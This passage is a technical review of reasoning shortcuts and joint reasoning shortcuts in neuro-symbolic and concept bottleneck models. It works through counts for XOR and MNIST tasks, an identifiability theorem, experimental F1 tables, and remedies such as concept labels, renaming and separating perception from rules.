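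Multiplication by zero explains the location. If *p*₁(0) and *p*₂(0) are the probabilities of a zero in each position, the probability of a zero product is

$$1 - \big(1-p_1(0)\big)\big(1-p_2(0)\big)$$

Once the model is 99% sure that the first digit is zero, a change in *p*₂(0), the probability that the second digit is zero, changes the predicted probability of a zero product by only a hundredth as much. How the model divides the remaining probability among the non-zero digits doesn't affect it. For non-zero products and all sums, an error in one digit always changes the answer, so errors go unnoticed only when two cancel out.

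Xu checked this by relabelling the multiplication task so that 7 took over the role of zero. After retraining, the model made 33 errors that left the label correct, all where 7 now determined the answer. Using a separate network for each digit position made little difference. That version made 101 such errors on products, again all at zero, but only one on sums, where it read a 2 and a 7 as a 7 and a 2.

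Label-preserving errors would fall mostly on zero products even without any special tendency in training. Xu simulated independent mistakes at each model's own error rates for each digit, and 99.9% of those that preserved the label also fell on zero products. But the trained models made 9.4 such errors per seed, compared with 6.2 in the simulation. All ten seeds showed an excess, with a mean of 3.2 and a 95% interval from 2.3 to 4.2, so mistakes on the two digits are not simply independent draws at those average rates. Xu attributes the excess to the weak training signal at zero, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

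These errors, which Xu calls shortcuts, are mistakes on single images rather than a systematic remapping, which would misread the same digit in almost every image. They affected 94 of the 3,800 tests with a zero product (about 2.5%), and the models read both digits correctly in 97% of all product tests. When the training data includes all digit pairs and one network reads both positions, multiplication doesn't allow any systematic remapping.

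The distinction affects the choice of remedy. When Xu added concept labels for a quarter of the training pairs with a zero product, there were 101 of these errors, compared with 94 without the labels. Concept labels help most when they rule out a wrong meaning, and here the network had already learned the right meanings from the other pairs.

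## What changes when the model must learn the rules as well?

The counts so far are for models that are given the rules. A concept bottleneck model instead trains a top layer, usually linear, to predict the label from the concepts, and some neuro-symbolic systems learn a table of rules together with the concepts. Without concept labels, such a model can get every training label right with the wrong concepts, the wrong rules or both. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

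Their example is MNIST-SumParity, in which the label records whether the sum of two digits is odd. Suppose the training data has no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can reduce each digit to its parity, 0 or 1, and learn subtraction as its rule. This works for every training pair, since 0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1. For a 4 followed by a 7, however, the model computes 0 − 1 = −1, which isn't a valid label. A model with the correct rule built in could also reduce digits to their parity, but it would still answer "odd" because 0 + 1 is odd.

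### When a learned solution counts as intended

If the model has neither concept labels nor given rules, nothing ties a learned concept to a particular name. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 has lost no information, provided its rules allow for the exchange. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count a solution as intended if it differs from the true one only in the order of the concepts and the names of their values, and the rules undo the difference:

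$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g) \qquad\qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\,\psi^{-1}(c)\big)$$

Here β is the learned rule and β\* the correct one, *P*_π reorders the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept separately. Any other solution that maximizes the likelihood is a joint reasoning shortcut.

An intended solution in this sense may not be ready for use. A car that consistently swaps the names of pedestrians and red lights meets the definition, but an engineer has to swap them back before reusing the extractor in the ambulance.

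The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)\Big\} - \prod_{n} m(n)!\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} n_i!$$

The sum now runs over pairs consisting of a remapping and a rule. The last term is the number of intended pairs, where *n*ᵢ is the number of values of concept *i* and *m*(*n*) is the number of concepts with *n* values.

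### Two-bit XOR with free rules

In the two-bit XOR task with complete data and an unrestricted extractor, a learned rule can give each of the four learned vectors the label 0 or 1. Suppose it gives the label 1 to *m* of them. The two true vectors with the label 1 can each go to any of these *m*, and the two with the label 0 can each go to any of the other 4 − *m*. The number of pairs that fit the labels is therefore

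$$\sum_{m=1}^{3} \binom{4}{m}\, m^2 (4-m)^2 = 36 + 96 + 36 = 168$$

In the intended pairs, the two bits can come in either order, and the model can keep or flip the values of each bit. That gives 2! × 2! × 2! = 8 pairs, which matches the formula. The rule is XOR if the model flips both bits or neither, and the opposite of XOR if it flips only one. The other 160 pairs are joint shortcuts.

When the rule is given, 16 remappings fit and only the identity counts as intended. The other 15 are shortcuts, but three of them only reorder or flip the bits, and these count as intended when the model must also learn the rule.

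One of the 160 joint shortcuts keeps the first bit and outputs the XOR of both bits as the second concept. Its rule returns the second concept. This shortcut gives all four inputs different concept vectors, so a reconstruction penalty would not exclude it.

Many of the 168 pairs differ only in the labels the rule gives to vectors that the extractor never outputs. If the extractor outputs only two of the four vectors, the labels of the other two have no effect. Counting each group of such pairs as one leaves 84, including the eight intended ones.

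The table shows how restrictions change the counts for complete data.

| Restriction | Given rule: fit | Given rule: intended | Learned rule: fit | Learned rule: intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 168 | 8 |
| Distinct vectors stay distinct | 4 | 1 | 24 | 8 |
| Separate network for each bit | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One shared network | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct rule supplied as training examples | not applicable | not applicable | 16 | 4 |
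| Concept labels for all four vectors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A shared network can represent only two of the eight intended pairs, so the formula must subtract two instead of eight for that architecture.

### What the task decides and what the developer chooses

When the model can learn any rule, a remapping fits the labels exactly when it never merges two true vectors that have different labels:

$$\alpha(g) = \alpha(g') \;\Rightarrow\; \beta^*(g) = \beta^*(g') \qquad \text{for all } g, g' \in \mathrm{supp}(G)$$

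When the model must also learn the rule, it only has to avoid mapping vectors with different labels to the same vector. A given rule is stricter, because the model must map each vector to one that has the right label under that rule.

Learning the rules as well can create shortcuts in a task that had none. The rule *Y* = 2·*C*₁ + *C*₂ has no shortcuts when it is given. If the model must learn it and the extractor is unrestricted, all 24 one-to-one remappings fit, but only eight of them are intended. Under the "or" rule, the number of shortcuts rises from 26 to 208.

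An unrestricted extractor with two or more concepts can always remap the concept vectors one-to-one, and the learned rule can then undo the remapping. No set of task labels prevents this. Bortolotti and colleagues note that even in the best case, multi-task training leaves every one-to-one remapping available.

Giving each concept its own network helps much more. If the data is also complete, every one-to-one solution is an intended one, so a joint shortcut has to merge values of some concept. It can merge two values only if exchanging one for the other never changes the label. In MNIST-Add, exchanging one digit for a different one always changes the sum, so there are no joint shortcuts. In MNIST-SumParity, exchanging a 3 for a 5 never changes the label, so the model can treat them as the same digit.

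The developer also chooses which rules the model can represent. Suppose the top layer of a concept bottleneck model is a linear classifier over two yes-or-no concepts. It can represent every Boolean function of two bits except XOR and its opposite, which leaves 14. Of the 168 pairs, 136 remain, and none of them is intended, so the model can get every label right only by learning the wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues found a linear layer too limited for both of their digit tasks and used one that assigns weights to pairs of digits.

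A more flexible layer allows the intended rule but also many others. For MNIST-SumParity with four digit values, their software counted 63 shortcuts when the rule was given and about 111,000 joint shortcuts when the model had to learn the rule too. (The main text says the digits run from 0 to 4, but the counts match the digits 0 to 3.) Most of the increase comes from rules that differ only in parts the model never uses, and ignoring those differences leaves about 127 joint shortcuts. With eight digit values, there are about 262,000 shortcuts when the rule is given and 5 × 10²⁰ joint shortcuts, or 4.2 million if the unused parts are ignored.

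The verifier of Takemura and colleagues cannot check such tasks, because it needs explicit rules.

### The identifiability theorem

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that maximizes the likelihood learns the intended concepts and rules, though the concepts may be ordered and named differently. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts, the concepts determine the label, and the inference layer satisfies extremality. The guarantee for given rules makes the same assumptions and is the special case in which only one rule is available.

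With two or more concepts, the count can reach zero only if the architecture or concept labels restrict the remappings. The theorem therefore applies to MNIST-Add when the extractor reads each digit image separately, but not when it reads both at once.

Layers that average over a learned table of rules satisfy extremality. A linear layer followed by a softmax does not in general. Bortolotti and colleagues show that it does under conditions on its weights, the main one being that for every concept vector, one label's weight exceeds all the others by at least log *M*. The probability of that label is then at least

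$$\frac{1}{1 + (|\mathcal{Y}|-1)/M}$$

where |𝒴| is the number of labels. For the 19 possible sums in MNIST-Add and *M* = 1,000, this is about 98.2%. A softmax layer with finite weights never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, so a concept bottleneck model can approach the optimum in the theorem but not reach it.

### Concept and rule quality after training

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models without concept labels, all of which processed each object separately. DeepProbLog had the correct rules, and the other five models learned theirs. Two of these were a concept bottleneck model and a self-explaining neural network, which also reconstructs the image. The other three were based on Deep Symbolic Learning, a 2023 system by Daniele and colleagues that learns a table of rules: the original system, a probabilistic variant, and that variant combined with BEARS.

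To score the concepts, the experimenters first found the renaming that best matched the learned values to the true ones. To score the rules, they gave the learned layer the true concepts under the matching names. The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over five runs, and concept collapse in percent.

| Model | MNIST-Add: labels | Concepts | Rules | MNIST-SumParity: labels | Concepts | Rules | Collapse |
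|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | given | 99 | 43 | given | 36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 54 | 66 |
| Self-explaining network | 97 | 80 | 75 | 99 | 49 | 53 | 1 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 52 | 80 |
| Probabilistic variant | 91 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 50 | 80 |
| Variant with BEARS | 76 | 87 | 67 | 99 | 30 | 36 | 22 |

Most models learned both the digits and addition on MNIST-Add, which has no joint shortcuts, but none did on MNIST-SumParity. A collapse of 80% means a model used only two of the ten digit names, almost certainly one for even digits and one for odd. The best renaming then gets only two digits right, which gives an F1 score of 6.7, close to the 7 in the table.

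The same merging explains the rule scores. A model that uses only two concepts trains just four of the 100 entries in its table of digit pairs. Those four may be correct for its two concepts, but the other 96 are arbitrary, so the rules do no better than chance on real digits. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the merging to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to favour simpler solutions.

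The third data set was a version of Clevr, a collection of rendered scenes with simple objects. Each scene had two to four objects and belonged to one of three classes, such as scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. All three models tested on it scored 99 on labels. On concepts, DeepProbLog scored 25, the concept bottleneck model 19 and the probabilistic variant 22. The two models that learned their rules scored only 1 on those rules.

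An ablation suggests that a concept bottleneck model can also fail where no deterministic joint shortcut exists. The version in the table had a small entropy term. Without it, the model still scored 98 on the sums in MNIST-Add, but only 74 on concepts and 37 on rules. One possible reason is *information leakage*, in which the top layer uses unintended information in the concept outputs. For example, it could treat a probability of 0.9 for a red light differently from 0.7. The count of joint shortcuts covers only definite concept vectors, so it misses information encoded in these probabilities.

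In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures of leakage, one between the concepts and the task and one between different concepts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested for leakage by swapping parts between models, combining the concept detector of one with the top layer of another. With full concept labels on a bird photograph data set, the swap lowered accuracy by less than one point. On a synthetic task, they gradually reduced the weight of the concept labels in training. The models kept near-perfect task accuracy, but accuracy after the swap and agreement with the true concepts fell to chance.

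Failing the exchange does not by itself show leakage, because two models would also fail if they had the same concepts under different names, which is harmless. Training one detector with several top layers and penalising the use of unreliable concepts roughly doubled accuracy after the exchange in the cases with leakage.

### Which remedies worked

Concept labels improve the concepts but may not determine the rules. Correct concepts and correct labels together determine the rule only if every combination of concepts occurs in training, because the rule can give missing combinations any label. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with a concept bottleneck model on the biased version of MNIST-SumParity, which has no even–odd pairs in training. They added concept labels, rule labels or both. Rule labels train the top layer directly on true concept vectors and their correct answers, without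 images. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, even–odd pairs | Rules, even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| None | All | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| All | None | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| All | All | 97 | 97 | 69 |

Only the combination gave good answers on the missing pairs, and it amounts to supplying both the concepts and the rules. Even then, the rule score had a standard deviation of 27 points. Rule labels alone barely improved the answers. This is consistent with the XOR count, where 12 of the 16 remappings that fit the correct rule are still shortcuts.

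On the unbiased version, concept labels improved every measure. Adding reconstruction, entropy or contrastive terms, even all three together, did not improve concepts or rules further, though contrastive learning consistently reduced concept collapse.

Less collapse did not mean better concepts, even though separate networks and complete data leave only merging shortcuts. This is probably because the collapse measure counts a name as used if even one image receives it. A network can use all ten names and still give the same name to some 3s and some 5s, and different names to two 3s. The self-explaining network shows the same pattern, with a collapse of 1% and a concept score of 49.

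In their August 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels and multi-task training help against joint shortcuts but cannot remove all of them. They consider it unknown whether stronger remedies exist.

### Renaming concepts after training

If a network reads every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4, a developer can swap the two names after training. The developer needs a few labelled images to see which learned value corresponds to which digit, and usually matches them with *Hungarian matching*, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total score, such as the highest correlation between learned and true values. If the model also learned its rules, the developer has to rename the entries in the rules too.

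Renaming also helps with some shortcuts when the rules are given, if the developer wants to reuse the extractor for another task. In CLE4EVR, some renamings remain when a separate function reads each property, and one labelled example of nearly every value is enough to undo them.

Renaming cannot separate merged concepts. If the network outputs the same value for two digits, any renaming gives both the same name. In the MNIST-Half shortcut that reads both 2s and 4s as 3s, a developer can correct the name the network gives to 3s but cannot give 2s and 4s different names. The best renaming gets four of the five digits right, and only new training can separate 2s from 4s.

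Scrambled concept vectors are an intermediate case. In the XOR shortcut whose second concept is the label, renaming each concept separately does not recover both bits, but a table that translates whole vectors does. This table has four entries, but with 20 yes-or-no concepts it would have over a million.

Marconato and colleagues therefore suggest adding a term against collapse during training and renaming the concepts afterwards. They also describe a reinforcement learning case in which renaming would be enough. An agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. A 2024 system by Umili and colleagues may swap the two concepts without affecting this task, but the swap can cause errors when the agent reuses the concepts in other tasks.

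In a 2025 follow-up, Dewidar and Umili present a method that also learns the rules. It uses shortcut detection to reduce the number of concepts and rule states, which makes the learned rules much more compact. The model would need new training for a later task that depends on a discarded distinction.

### Separating perception from rules

Some recent systems avoid learning concepts and rules from the same labels. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that first trains a network to recognise properties such as shape, colour and size, with concept labels for as little as 1% of the data. It then converts the network's predictions into logical facts and passes them to Popper, a program that searches for rules that explain a few examples. Because the search cannot change the network, a wrong rule cannot alter what the concepts mean.

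The system still has difficulty predicting every concept in a complex rule correctly at once, because errors in perception add up. If a network recognised each property correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four properties right for each of two objects only about 66% of the time.

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) compared several ways of reasoning about images with a vision-language model. One task was to compute the XOR of a row of handwritten bits. They fine-tuned models on rows of three bits and tested them on both three-bit and longer rows. In one set-up, a language model applied the rule to the bits that the vision-language model had recognised, and in another, an exact logical circuit did. The figures are percentages.

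| Method | 3 bits | 5 bits | 7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers, no separate concepts | 99.8 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Recognised bits, language model applies the rule | 51.1 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Recognised bits, exact circuit | 97.4 | 72.8 | 60.3 |
| Exact circuit after fine-tuning on concept labels | 99.8 | 90.5 | 83.8 |
| *Concept accuracy before fine-tuning* | 97.1 | 64.5 | 48.8 |
| *Concept accuracy after fine-tuning* | 99.8 | 88.4 | 74.9 |

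The model fine-tuned on answers was nearly perfect on three bits but no better than chance on longer rows, so it had not learned XOR as a general rule. The vision-language model read nearly all of the three-bit rows correctly, but the language model still performed at chance on them, so its errors came from the rule and not from the concepts. These models had 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

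With the exact circuit, the remaining errors came from perception. Some left the answer correct, because two misread bits cancel out under XOR. The effect was larger in a task of deciding whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour. With seven objects, answer accuracy was 92.2% but concept accuracy was 62.4%. Fine-tuning on concept labels from images with three objects raised concept accuracy on seven objects to 85.8% and answer accuracy to 97.4%.
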